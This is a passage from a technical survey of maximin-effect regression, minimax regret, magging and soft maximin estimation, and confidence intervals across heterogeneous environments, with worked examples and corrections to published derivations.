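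Mo and colleagues go further by treating the observed environments as a random sample from a larger collection. They bound how far the estimated predictor's worst regret over the whole collection exceeds the best possible value. For linear regression with $p$ predictors, $K$ environments and at least $n_{\min}$ observations in each, the bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p + \log K}{n_{\min}}} + \Big(\frac{p\log(K/p)}{K}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

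The number $\alpha$ describes how rarely a randomly drawn environment falls close to any given one, including the worst. If the coefficients vary in all $p$ directions, $\alpha$ is at least $p$, because the chance of landing within a small distance $t$ of a given point shrinks like $t^p$. With ten predictors, halving the second term would take roughly a thousand times as many environments. The bound may be pessimistic, but with only a few dozen observed hospitals it gives little assurance about unseen ones.

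### The case for regret

Regret is a predictor's error in an environment minus the lowest error that any predictor in the class could achieve there, so it excludes error that no predictor in the class could avoid. Mo and colleagues also argue from consistency that if a known linear function $X^\top\delta$ is added to every response, the solution should move by exactly $\delta$, as ordinary least squares does. The minimax regret and minimax squared-error solutions do this, but the maximin effect does not. For example, with one covariate of variance 1, coefficients of −1 and 1 in two environments, and equal noise, all three worst-case solutions are zero. Adding 3 to both coefficients moves the minimax regret solution to 3 but the maximin effect only to 2.

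In a routine analysis of patients' blood pressure before and after treatment, a researcher can predict either the final value or the change, with the initial value among the predictors. Least squares and minimax regret give equivalent forecasts either way. The maximin effect may not, because its baseline is a prediction of zero, which means an average final value in one analysis and an average change in the other.

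Theory for another kind of uncertainty set gives regret some further support. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) allow the future distribution to be any within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed one, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They judge each method by its regret under the future distribution. Minimising the worst-case regret achieves the best possible rate, while minimising the worst-case squared error can fall short by a factor that grows with the numbers of predictors and responses. But with a single response, both achieve the best rate, so their regrets differ by at most a constant factor.

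Regret can also lead to a questionable choice, as a second example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, and three candidate predictors have the following risks in two environments:

| Predictor | Risk in first environment | Risk in second environment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5 + \epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5 + \epsilon$ |

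Minimax regret selects $f_2$, which is better than $f_3$ by only $\epsilon$ in the first environment and worse by 0.5 in the second. Minimising the largest risk selects $f_3$, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. Minimax regret selects $f_2$ because $f_1$, a poor choice overall, sets a benchmark of zero in the first environment. They suggest that this can happen in practice when the best predictors differ greatly between environments, possibly because of overfitting.

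Raw squared error is also the natural score when the size of the errors is what matters. For example, a wrong forecast of electricity demand costs the same whether or not a better forecast was possible.

### The case for explained variance

Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered both squared error and explained variance when they defined the maximin effect. They chose explained variance partly because analysts want to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction. The maximin effect protects against this in every observed environment, but minimising the largest regret or squared error does not, as the value of −2 in the three-environment example shows.

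Minimax regret gives up only a limited amount of protection. Let $V^*$ be the best guaranteed explained variance and $R^*$ the smallest possible worst-case regret. Mo and colleagues show that when the environments share $\Sigma$, the minimax regret predictor has an explained variance of at least $V^* - R^*$ in every environment. This is because its explained variance in environment $e$ is $\|b_e\|^2$, which is at least $V^*$, minus its regret, which is at most $R^*$. In the example the bound is $1 - 4 = -3$. If the environments are similar, $R^*$ is small and the two approaches nearly agree.

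Their second reason was robustness to added environments. They object that a small group with unusual coefficients can drastically change the squared-error solution. Such a group can also drastically change the regret solution. Adding an environment with coefficients $(1, 11)$ to the example moves the minimax regret solution from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 5)$, which has an explained variance of −34 in the environment with coefficients $(1, -1)$. The maximin effect stays at $(1, 0)$.

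An uninformative environment does the opposite. If the new environment's coefficients are $(0, 0)$, the maximin effect becomes zero, while the minimax regret solution stays at $(1, 1)$. Mo and colleagues regard this shrinkage as a weakness and see no clear reason to want it, especially with few predictors. Whether it is a weakness depends on how much harm comes from acting on a wrong prediction. Zero is a sensible baseline for a trader who can stay out of the market, but it may not be for a hospital that must estimate every patient's risk.

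Explained variance is also easier than regret to combine with prior knowledge about a new population. Wang and colleagues let the analyst restrict the mixture weights, for example to those within some distance of a prior guess. The maximin problem remains a convex quadratic programme under any convex restriction, but minimax regret becomes NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for all cases. This is because explained variance is linear in the mixture weights, while regret is convex and therefore largest at a corner of the permitted region. Without a restriction, the only corners are the environments, but a general region can have too many corners to check.

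The benchmark for explained variance is the mean square of the response, which can be computed directly from the data. Regret needs the error of the best predictor in each environment, which has to be estimated. If the linear model holds with constant noise variance, using the fitted least squares error as the benchmark raises the apparent regret of a fixed predictor by $p\sigma_e^2/n_e$ on average. With $p = 20$ predictors, $n_e = 100$ observations and a noise variance of $\sigma_e^2 = 10$, this adds 2. Regret is meant to remove the effect of noise, but the estimated regret still partly depends on it, especially in small environments.

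### Evidence from medical data

Mo and colleagues used data from 100 American kidney transplant centres to compare pooled least squares, minimax regret, the maximin effect and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest raw loss over known groups. The task was to predict the time until transplant failure or death from characteristics of the patient and donor. The data covered 41,799 patients whose transplant had failed or who had died, with 210 to 1,255 patients per centre, and 100 from each centre were set aside for testing. On the original data, all four methods had similar worst-case regret, and pooling did slightly better than the rest, even though minimax regret is designed to minimise this measure.

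The methods' results differed only after the researchers altered the data from one centre, chosen because it had the largest sum of regression residuals. Adding noise to its responses made group DRO's worst-case regret rise much faster than that of the other methods. Changing the effects of its predictors made pooling and the maximin effect perform considerably worse. Minimax regret was comparable to or better than the others throughout. The experiment confirms how the methods respond to each kind of difference, but the real centres may not have differed enough for the choice of method to matter.

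Konti and colleagues applied the same idea to classification, calling regret "excess loss". They estimated the best achievable loss in each group by cross-validation and subtracted a margin for uncertainty. In a national health survey of 17,005 American adults, they gave three groups separate sets of predictors so that the best achievable losses differed. Their method's worst excess loss was 0.278, against 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. On the original groups, whose best achievable losses were closer together, group DRO did better using only the predictors that all groups shared (0.262 against 0.280). Their method also changes how groups share information, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of using excess loss. Their separate experiments suggest that excess loss helps when the best achievable losses differ and the estimates are reliable.

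The estimates of the best loss were less reliable in a heart disease dataset with 920 patients from four hospitals. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, making the hospital appear to have much more room for improvement. When each hospital had separate predictors, the method's worst excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. Konti and colleagues name the unreliable estimates and the part of their method that aligns the groups as likely reasons for the higher loss.

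## Estimating maximin effects from known and unknown groups

The maximin effect depends on every environment's coefficients, which have to come from finite data. To estimate it, an analyst splits the $n$ observations into $G$ groups and treats each group as a sample from one environment. The groups may be real units, such as hospitals, or sets of observations that the analyst has put together. Let $X_g$ be the matrix of predictors and $Y_g$ the vector of responses in group $g$, which has $n_g$ observations. The sample version of explained variance is

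$$\hat V_g(\beta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\big[\,y_i^2 - (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2\,\big],$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the predictors and the response of observation $i$.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann minimise the largest negative explained variance plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \Big[\max_g\big\{-\hat V_g(\beta)\big\} + \tau\,\|\beta\|_q\Big].$$

With $q = 1$ the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso, and sets many of them to exactly zero. With $q = 2$ it shrinks all of them, as in ridge regression. The penalty is unnecessary ($\tau = 0$) if every group has far more observations than there are predictors. Otherwise the analyst can hold out some data from each group and choose the $\tau$ that maximises the lowest explained variance across the held-out groups.

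### Direct computation

The objective is convex, but it has kinks where two groups tie for the worst. Coordinate descent, a standard algorithm for the lasso that changes one coefficient at a time, can get stuck at these kinks. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggested it for the maximin estimator too, but Lund, Mogensen and Hansen (2018) point out in *Soft Maximin Estimation for Heterogeneous Array Data* that it does not always find the solution. For example, suppose two uncorrelated predictors have variance 1, and the coefficient vectors in two groups are $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$. The maximin effect is $(1, 1)$, which explains a variance of 2 in both groups. But starting from zero, changing either coefficient alone makes the explained variance negative in one of the groups, so coordinate descent never leaves zero.

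Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proposed iteratively reweighted regression. It starts with a pooled fit, computes the explained variance in each group, and refits with weights proportional to $\hat V_g^{\,r-1}$, where $r$ is a small positive number. This gives more weight to groups with little explained variance. A few rounds are usually enough. The justification is that $\big(\sum_g \hat V_g^{\,r}\big)^{1/r}$ approximates the smallest explained variance as $r$ approaches zero.

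That limit is wrong. The expression approaches the minimum as $r$ goes to minus infinity. Maximising it with $r$ near zero amounts to maximising the product of the explained variances. With one predictor of variance 1 and coefficients 1 and 3, the reweighting converges to about 1.27, whereas the maximin effect is 1 and the pooled coefficient is 2. Lund and colleagues also judge the approximation theoretically invalid and could not get it to work in practice. Meinshausen and Bühlmann used it with $r = 0.01$ for their currency forecasts, so the steadier forecasts there probably came from a compromise between pooling and the maximin effect.

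Their other shortcut uses a penalty so large that it almost forces every coefficient to zero. Multiplied out, $\hat V_g$ has a linear term, $2\beta^\top X_g^\top Y_g/n_g$, and a quadratic term, which is negligible beside the linear one when the coefficients are tiny. With the lasso-type penalty and groups of equal size, what remains is a linear programme:

$$\min_\beta\ \|\beta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^\top X_g^\top Y_g \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } g .$$

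The solution gives the direction of the coefficient vector, and a one-dimensional fit then sets its length. If the constraints have no solution, the penalised estimator is zero for every positive penalty.

The programme uses the data only through the products $X_g^\top Y_g$, which contain one number for each predictor in each group. With 3,000 observations in three groups, these products take up a thousandth of the space of the full predictor matrix. At other penalties, the computation requires either that matrix or a separate $p \times p$ matrix for each group, where $p$ is the number of predictors.

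The shortcut is faster because it ignores the correlations between predictors. With one group and a ridge penalty, it reduces to marginal regression, in which each coefficient is proportional to the inner product of its predictor with the response. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend it for very noisy data or as a quick first estimate, and treat its performance as a lower bound on what a well-tuned penalty could achieve.

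### Magging

Magging avoids the kinks by fitting the groups separately and looking for the worst case only afterwards. Bühlmann and Meinshausen define it in four steps:

1. Fit a regression in each group to get coefficient vectors $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_G$. Any regression method will do.
2. Use each vector to predict all $n$ observations, and store the average products of these predictions in a $G \times G$ matrix $Q$, with entries $Q_{gh} = \hat b_g^\top X^\top X\,\hat b_h / n$.
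3. Find the weights $w_g$, non-negative and summing to one, that minimise $\sum_{g,h} w_g w_h Q_{gh}$.
4. Return $\sum_g w_g \hat b_g$.

Suppose the fitted coefficient vectors in two groups are $(1, -4)$ and $(1, 6)$, and the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1. The diagonal entries of $Q$ are 17 and 37, and the off-diagonal entries are both −23. The quadratic programme in the third step gives the groups weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the maximin estimate is $(1, 0)$.

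The shared coefficient survives because the weights sum to one. If each vector is a common part $c$ plus a group-specific part $d_g$, then

$$\sum_g w_g\,(c + d_g) = c + \sum_g w_g d_g .$$

No choice of weights changes $c$, but the group-specific parts can cancel each other, although not always exactly. The programme minimises the size of the whole prediction, so if the group-specific parts are correlated with $c$, the weights may leave some of them in place to offset part of it.

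Magging does not use the response after the first step. This distinguishes it from stacking, another way of combining models, which chooses the weights that best predict the response and needs held-out predictions to avoid overfitting. The separate fits in magging can also run in parallel. Even on one machine, if fitting time grows with the square of the sample size, ten fits, each to a tenth of the data, together take a tenth of the time of one pooled fit.

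Rothenhäusler and colleagues construct confidence intervals for the maximin effect. They describe magging as the plug-in estimate of this effect, because magging applies the closest-point theorem to fitted coefficients. If the groups share a sample second-moment matrix, magging with least squares fits gives exactly the unpenalised maximin estimator. Magging can fail to find the best worst-case predictor when the covariates' distributions differ between groups.

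Bühlmann and Meinshausen tested magging on 50 simulated recordings of a signal. Each recording contained the same two frequencies, noise, and seven other frequencies drawn at random from a list of 100, with random phases. They estimated the signal in each recording by least squares and then combined the estimates. The plain average, which was identical to the pooled estimate here, looked little like the common signal, while magging and the direct maximin estimator both matched it closely. The evidence is a set of plots from one simulation. Its design suits the method because sine waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full period, so the disturbances barely interfere with the common signal.

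### The cost of many groups

For known groups of equal size, Meinshausen and Bühlmann bound how far the estimator falls short of the best guaranteed explained variance, $V^*$. They use a version that requires the absolute coefficients to sum to at most $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is large enough to admit the true coefficients of every group. If all predictors lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$

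$$\min_g V_g(\hat\beta) \ \ge\ V^* - \frac{1}{\sqrt{n/G}}\left[6\kappa^2\sqrt{2\log\frac{2p^2G}{\alpha}} + 4\sigma\kappa\sqrt{2\log\frac{2pG}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\alpha}}\,\right].$$

The first term in the brackets accounts for errors in the sample second moments of the predictors, and the second accounts for noise in the response. Both grow only slowly with the number of predictors.

The number of groups matters more, because each group's explained variance is estimated from its own $n/G$ observations, and an error in any of these estimates can change which group looks worst. With 10,000 observations, the factor in front of the brackets is 0.02 for four groups and 0.1 for a hundred.

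Differences between the groups' coefficients act as extra noise when a lasso estimates the pooled coefficients, but they do not appear directly in the bound. They can still affect it through $\kappa$, since one group with very large coefficients raises $\kappa$ for all groups.

The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative about a particular dataset. For example, with 100,000 observations, ten groups, 100 predictors, $\kappa = \sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound permits a loss of 0.51, although $V^*$ cannot exceed 1.

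Adding groups can make magging underestimate an effect even when the effect is the same in every group. Suppose a single predictor has a true coefficient of 1 in all of 20 groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.25. As long as the estimates are all positive, magging returns the smallest, which averages about 0.53. The pooled estimate would be centred on 1 with a standard error of about 0.06. Magging shrinks the coefficient because it does not separate sampling noise from real differences between environments.

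Bühlmann and Meinshausen also bound the error of magging. Let $\eta_1$ be the largest squared error of any group's fit, measured in the $\Sigma$ norm, and $\eta_2$ the largest error in any entry of the sample second-moment matrices. They prove that the squared distance between the magging estimate and the maximin effect is at most $6\eta_1 + 4\eta_2\kappa^2$.

This bound is too optimistic, because the proof omits a cross term of order $\sqrt{\eta_1}$. Suppose the second moments are known exactly, with $\Sigma$ the identity, and the true vectors are $(1, -0.1)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, so the maximin effect is $(1, 0)$. If the fits are $(0.99, -0.1)$ and $(1.01, 0.1)$, then $\eta_1$ is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0006. Magging returns about $(0.99, -0.10)$, whose squared distance from the maximin effect is 0.0099. The estimate still converges to the maximin effect as the fits improve, but more slowly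 than the theorem implies.

### When the groups are unknown

Sometimes no label shows which observations share coefficients, so the analyst has to construct the groups. Groups that mix observations with different coefficients can hide the differences. Suppose a predictor's coefficient is 3 for half of the observations and −1 for the other half, so the maximin effect is zero. In random groups of 100 observations, the average coefficient is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Almost every group then shows a positive effect, and the maximin estimate is also positive.

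Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore require some pure groups, in which all observations have the same coefficients. Their Pareto condition uses the idea of an essential subset, a subset of the possible coefficient vectors with the same maximin effect as the full set. The condition holds if, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, there is at least one pure group for each vector in such a subset. The remaining groups can be mixtures, because their average coefficients lie inside the convex hull and cannot bring it closer to the origin. If the maximin effect is itself one of the possible vectors, a single pure group is enough.

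Bühlmann and Meinshausen make a weaker assumption for magging, that the maximin effect lies in the convex hull of the groups' average coefficient vectors. In the example with coefficients 3 and −1, this would hold if one group had a positive average and another a negative one, even if both groups mixed the two coefficients.

Consecutive blocks are a natural choice for data ordered in time. Meinshausen and Bühlmann analyse a model in which the coefficients stay the same from one observation to the next with probability $1 - \delta$, and are otherwise redrawn at random from $J$ possible vectors. Any constant stretch at least twice as long as a block must contain a whole block. From this they derive that the Pareto condition holds if

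$$G \ge \frac{4n\delta J}{\gamma}$$

and the series is long enough for every vector to turn up. The second requirement is roughly $\delta n/J \ge \log(2J/\gamma)$. The published version has the reciprocal of the logarithm, which does not follow from the calculation.

With two possible vectors, a redraw every 10,000 observations on average and $\gamma = 0.1$, the blocks can contain at most 125 observations each, and the series must have about 74,000. The calculation is conservative, since much longer blocks would often be pure. Shorter blocks are more likely to be pure, but they give less precise estimates. The three blocks in the currency example had more than 150,000 observations each, so they would be pure only if the coefficients changed very rarely.

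### Outliers and random groups

If the observations have no time order, the analyst can draw groups at random. This works if most observations share one coefficient vector $b^*$ and a fraction $\epsilon$ are outliers with other coefficients. Suppose every outlier's coefficient vector $u$ satisfies $\langle b^*, u\rangle \ge \|b^*\|^2$, so that $b^*$ is the maximin effect. One group without outliers is then enough to satisfy the Pareto condition.

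In a large dataset, a group of $m$ observations is clean with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. The probability that none of $G$ independently drawn groups is clean is $\big(1 - (1-\epsilon)^m\big)^G$. Setting this to at most $\gamma$ and taking logarithms gives

$$G \ \ge\ \frac{\log \gamma}{\log\big(1 - (1-\epsilon)^m\big)} .$$

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by the one in the denominator reverses the inequality and leaves a positive number. The published formula mistakenly has $\log(1/\gamma)$ in the numerator, which makes the right-hand side negative, so any number of groups would appear to suffice.

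With 5% outliers and a required probability of 95%, the numbers are:

| Observations per group | Chance that a group is clean | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 7 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.59% | 505 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | about 85,000 |

An observation can belong to several groups, so $m$ can be much larger than $n/G$. The error bound for this setting has $\sqrt{m}$ in place of $\sqrt{n/G}$ and depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. Larger groups therefore seem preferable until the number of groups needed becomes unmanageable.

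The shrinkage from noise makes them less attractive. With one predictor of variance 1, noise variance 1 and the outliers left out, the smallest of 38 independent estimates from 50 observations each lies about 0.3 below the true coefficient on average. The shortfall is also about 0.3 for 505 estimates from 100 observations each, because the extra groups cancel the gain in precision.

Outliers with arbitrary coefficients can shrink the estimated effect, but if at least one group has no outliers, they can't inflate it, apart from sampling error. For outliers in the noise rather than the coefficients, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest replacing the sample explained variance with a robust version.

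### Annual reports with four million predictors

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the maximal-penalty estimator on the annual reports of American companies from 1996 to 2000. The predictors were the frequencies of words and word pairs in a report, and the response was the volatility of the company's share price over the following year, compared with its volatility before the report. They trained on 3,000 reports and tested on just over 16,000, with between 1,000 and 4,272,227 predictors. They compared the estimator with pooled lasso and ridge regression, whose penalties they chose by cross-validation.

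The reports were in chronological order but not divided into groups. One version of the maximin estimator used three groups. The other chose the number of groups by splitting the training reports into random halves 100 times. Each time, the researchers fitted the estimator to consecutive blocks in one half and recorded its worst explained variance over five blocks in the other. They picked the number of groups with the highest average. The two versions performed almost equally well.

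To measure performance, they drew random sets of 500 reports and summed the products of the standardised predictions and responses in each set. The pooled estimators' scores varied more between sets, especially the lasso's, although the lasso's average was similar to that of its maximin counterpart. The pooled estimators' performance also dropped more from training to test data, most clearly in the ridge comparison. With 10,000 predictors or fewer, the cross-validated lasso selected no predictors, while the maximin estimator still found a weak signal.

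For ridge-type estimation, the maximin estimator was more than ten times faster than the pooled one when cross-validation chose the number of groups, and about a thousand times faster with three groups. This speed comes from the maximal penalty, not from protecting the worst group, because a pooled estimator with the same penalty would need even fewer products. The difference in penalties may also explain some of the smaller gap between training and test results. Because random sets of 500 reports contain similar mixtures of years, their scores do not show how either method did in its worst year.

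### Between pooling and the maximin effect

Soft maximin estimation, the method that Lund and colleagues propose, smooths out the kinks. It replaces the largest negative explained variance with

$$\frac{1}{\zeta}\log\sum_{g=1}^G e^{-\zeta \hat V_g(\beta)},$$

where $\zeta$ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. This function is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\log(G)/\zeta$. The guarantee for known groups therefore carries over with an extra loss of at most $\log(G)/\zeta$.

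The gradient of the new function is a weighted average of the groups' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{-\zeta \hat V_g(\beta)}$. A large $\zeta$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst group, so the solution approaches the maximin estimator. As $\zeta$ approaches zero, the weights become equal, and the solution approaches pooled least squares if the groups are the same size. For two groups with coefficients 1 and 3 and a single predictor of variance 1, the solution moves from 2 at $\zeta = 0$ to 1.68 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.5 and 1.03 at 1.

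The same value of $\zeta$ can have different effects in different datasets, because it multiplies an explained variance. Recording the response in metres instead of centimetres divides the explained variance by 10,000, so $\zeta$ must be 10,000 times larger to have the same effect.

Lund and colleagues designed their software for images and films, where the predictors form a regular grid and the groups share the same predictor matrix. In a simulation, they hid a brief, localised signal in 100 short films, each with its own strong periodic disturbances and noise. They fitted a model with 2,300 coefficients to 14 of the films at a time, 70 times per method, and measured its squared error on films outside the training set. Soft maximin with $\zeta = 200$ had the lowest average error. Pooling did no better than predicting zero, and magging did only slightly better, which they call surprising.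 The disturbances resembled those in the example where magging had succeeded, but there were 14 groups to combine instead of 50.

They also analysed recordings of activity in the visual cortex of 13 ferrets shown a visual stimulus. They trained each method on two animals and tested it on the other eleven, for all 78 possible pairs. A training set had about 26 million observations on average, divided into 42 trials that served as groups. Soft maximin with $\zeta = 200$ again had the lowest average error, but the error from pooling was close to it. Magging had the highest error, although it beat the zero prediction fairly consistently.

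Soft maximin took 9 to 19 seconds to fit, depending on $\zeta$, compared with 26 seconds for pooling and 931 seconds for magging. Running the magging fits in parallel would have saved much of that time, but computing the weights alone took 45 seconds.

Lund and colleagues attribute the small advantage over pooling to the similarity of the animals' responses across trials. Magging's poor result is also to be expected if the groups differ mainly by noise, because it then shrinks the signal unnecessarily. The experiments show that partial protection can improve average prediction error, but they do not show which method performs best in the worst group, which is the performance that the maximin effect optimises.

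## Confidence intervals and prediction for a new population

Sampling noise biases the estimated maximin effect towards zero, so analysts need to know how far the estimate may be from the truth. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works if the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value. But the maximin estimate is the point closest to the origin in an estimated convex hull, so its distribution can be skewed and centred away from the true value, however large the sample.

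### Why ordinary intervals fail

Two environments are enough to show the problem. Write $\Gamma_{ef} = b_e^\top\Sigma\,b_f$. The maximin effect is $w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_2$ with

$$w = \frac{\Gamma_{22} - \Gamma_{12}}{\Gamma_{11} + \Gamma_{22} - 2\Gamma_{12}},$$

except that $w$ is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The denominator is the squared distance between the two coefficient vectors. If $w$ is well inside the interval from 0 to 1 and the vectors are far apart, small errors in the coefficients cause proportionally small errors in $w$, and the estimate is approximately normal. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, another version of *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects*, identifies two situations in which this breaks down.

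Confidence intervals can cover the maximin effect too rarely when the true weight is at or near 0 or 1. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity and the two environments have coefficient vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$. The first environment's weight is then $w = 0$, and the maximin effect is $(1, 0)$. Let every estimated coefficient have an independent normal error with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. In half of all samples, the formula gives a negative weight, which is replaced by 0, so the estimate is the second environment's estimated vector. In the other half, the first environment gets some weight. The estimated second coefficient is therefore approximately the larger of two independent normal variables, both with mean zero, the true value, and with standard deviations $\sigma$ and $0.71\sigma$. On average it is $0.49\sigma$ too high. A nominal 95% interval for this coefficient covers the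 true value only about 90% of the time, even if the analyst knows the estimate's exact standard deviation. More data do not improve the coverage, because the bias shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$.

The other situation arises when the environments are nearly identical. If both vectors are $(1, 0)$, the true hull is a single point and any weight gives the right answer. The estimated hull is a short segment with a random direction, so the estimated weight is nearly always 0 or 1, depending on which environment has the smaller estimated first coefficient. As a result, the estimate of that coefficient is about $0.56\sigma$ too low on average.

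In Guo's simulations, neither subsampling nor the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on data redrawn from the sample, gave valid confidence intervals in these situations.

### The first confidence regions

Rothenhäusler and colleagues had earlier derived confidence regions for the case where the estimate is approximately normal. They consider known groups of $n$ observations each, with a least squares fit in every group. Near the true values, magging is approximately a linear function of the fitted coefficients and the sample second moments. This gives a covariance matrix $W$ for the estimate $\hat b$, with one part from errors in the coefficients and another from errors in the second moments. The confidence region is an ellipsoid containing every vector $b$ with

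$$(\hat b - b)^\top\,\hat W^{-1}\,(\hat b - b) \ \le\ \tau/n,$$

where $\tau$ is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are predictors.

The proof requires the weights to be unique and at least two of them to be positive. It also requires that no group with zero weight lies on the plane that passes through the maximin effect and is perpendicular to the line from the origin to that effect. The group at $(1, 2)$ in the example violates this last condition. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the conditions hold with probability one if the true coefficients come from a continuous distribution. However, if $(1, 2)$ is changed to $(0.99, 2)$, all the conditions hold, but with standard errors of 0.1 the estimate behaves almost exactly as before.

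Even when the conditions held, the confidence regions needed large samples to achieve high coverage. In simulations where each group had its own active predictor, coverage with three groups and three predictors was 92% at 100 observations per group and 95% at 500. With 80 groups and 80 predictors, it was 38% at 200 observations per group and 92% at 4,000.

When all groups had identical coefficients, which violates the conditions, coverage was usually 99% or more with at least 100 observations per group. The confidence regions were too large because the estimated variance can become very large when the fitted vectors are close together. But coverage fell to zero with 80 predictors and 100 observations per group, where the estimate was strongly biased towards zero.

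### Sampling the weights

Guo's method separates the uncertainty about the weights from the uncertainty about each environment's coefficients. It allows more predictors than observations, so it starts from lasso fits. For one coefficient of the maximin effect, with $L$ environments, the steps are:

1. Estimate that coefficient in each environment and correct it for the lasso's shrinkage, which makes the estimate approximately normal.
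2. Estimate the matrix $\Gamma$. Inserting the lasso coefficients into its formula gives biased entries, so add correction terms computed from the residuals. Estimate the covariance of the errors in the matrix's $L(L+1)/2$ distinct entries.
3. Draw 500 random matrices around the estimate from a normal distribution with a slightly enlarged version of this covariance. Discard any draw with an entry unusually far from its estimate.
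4. Find the weights that minimise $w^\top\Gamma w$ for each remaining matrix.
5. Treat each set of weights as if it were exact, and compute an ordinary normal interval for the weighted average of the coefficients from step 1.
6. Take the union of all these intervals.

The actual error in the estimated matrix behaves like one more draw from the distribution in step 3. With enough draws, one of them nearly cancels this error and gives almost the true weights, so the interval from that draw has close to the nominal coverage. Nobody can tell which draw it is, so the method takes the union of the intervals. If each interval has a nominal level of 95% and the discarding in step 3 uses its default level of 1%, the union therefore covers the truth with a probability of at least 94% in large samples.

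The number of draws the theory requires grows very fast with the number of environments. The error of the best draw shrinks like $M^{-2/(L(L+1))}$, where $M$ is the number of draws and $L$ is the number of environments. Halving the error takes 8 times as many draws with two environments and about 33,000 times as many with five. Yet 500 draws seem to be enough in practice. Even with ten environments, the intervals in Guo's simulations erred mainly by covering too often, probably because the union is wide enough without a near-perfect draw.

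The theory also assumes that the linear model is correct in every environment and that the coefficient vectors are linearly independent, so no two environments can have the same coefficients. The sample size in each environment has to be much larger than $(s\log p)^2$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients and $s$ is the largest number of non-zero coefficients in any environment. In one simulation with $s=14$ and $p=500$, $(s\log p)^2$ was about 7,600, but the intervals already reached the desired coverage with 200 observations per environment.

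Guo compared the method with normal intervals that used the estimate's true standard deviation, which an analyst would not know. In nine difficult settings, the normal intervals covered the truth 70% to 85% of the time and the new intervals 96% to 99%, but the new intervals were 1.5 to 2.0 times as long. In a tenth setting without either problem, the normal interval covered the truth 94% of the time and the new one 99%, at 1.35 times the length. Unlike these normal intervals, the earlier ellipsoids covered the truth too often when the groups were identical, probably because they used an estimated variance, which becomes inflated when the groups are similar.

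### Stabilising the weights

Near-identical environments make the intervals long, because each draw can give very different weights. Guo therefore proposes a ridge version, which chooses the weights that minimise

$$w^\top\Gamma w + \delta\sum_e w_e^2 .$$

The penalty pulls the weights towards equality, and a very large $\delta$ gives the plain average of the environments' coefficients. In the simulation with 14 non-zero coefficients, where the two environments differed in a single coefficient, the intervals at $\delta = 2$ were about half as long as those without the penalty.

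The ridge penalty $\delta$ can weaken the guarantee on explained variance. For one predictor of variance 1 with coefficients 1 and 3, the ridge solution stays at the maximin effect of 1 until $\delta$ exceeds 2. At $\delta = 4$ it is 1.33, and the guaranteed explained variance falls from 1 to 0.89. Guo proves that the loss is at most $2\delta$ times the difference between the largest weight and the sum of the squared weights. The confidence interval is also for the ridge version of the effect, so a shorter interval does not mean that the maximin effect itself is known more precisely.

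### Yeast in five growth media

Guo applied the method to 1,008 offspring of a cross between a laboratory strain and a wine strain of yeast. The predictors were 4,410 genetic markers, the response was colony size, and the environments were five growth media, including ethanol and lactose. The markers explained 51% to 69% of the variance in colony size, depending on the medium.

Guo examined ten preselected markers. Four had effects of the same sign in nearly all media. One of these four, in the gene KRE33, which yeast needs to survive, had the clearest maximin effect. The other three became significant only at larger values of $\delta$, where the estimate is closer to a plain average. Three more markers had significant effects in one or two media but opposite or negligible effects elsewhere, and their maximin effects were not significant. The last three had no significant effect in any medium.

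Guo suggests that the first four markers may have a causal interpretation and deserve further study. The evidence for stable signs comes mainly from the separate intervals for each medium, since a maximin coefficient can be non-zero even when the effect changes sign. The intervals may be too short, because the standard errors in step 5 treat the environments as independent. The data for all five media come from the same 1,008 offspring, so their errors may be correlated.

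### Using predictors from the target population

A new hospital may have records of its patients' characteristics but no outcomes. It can estimate its distribution of predictors from these records, but not the relation between predictors and response. Guo assumes that this relation is some mixture of the relations in the source environments and maximises the explained variance guaranteed among the hospital's own patients. The solution is again the point of the hull closest to the origin, but the norm now uses the target's second-moment matrix $\Sigma_Q$, so that $\Gamma_{ef} = b_e^\top\Sigma_Q b_f$. The sources no longer need a common second-moment matrix, because explained variance is measured only in the target population.

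The same source models can therefore give different maximin effects for different hospitals. Suppose the coefficient vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the predictors are uncorrelated. If both predictors have variance 1 in the target population, the maximin effect is $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the second instead has variance 4, the maximin effect is $(0.8, 0.2)$. The second predictor now has more influence on the predictions, so its coefficient, which is nonzero in only one source, is made smaller.

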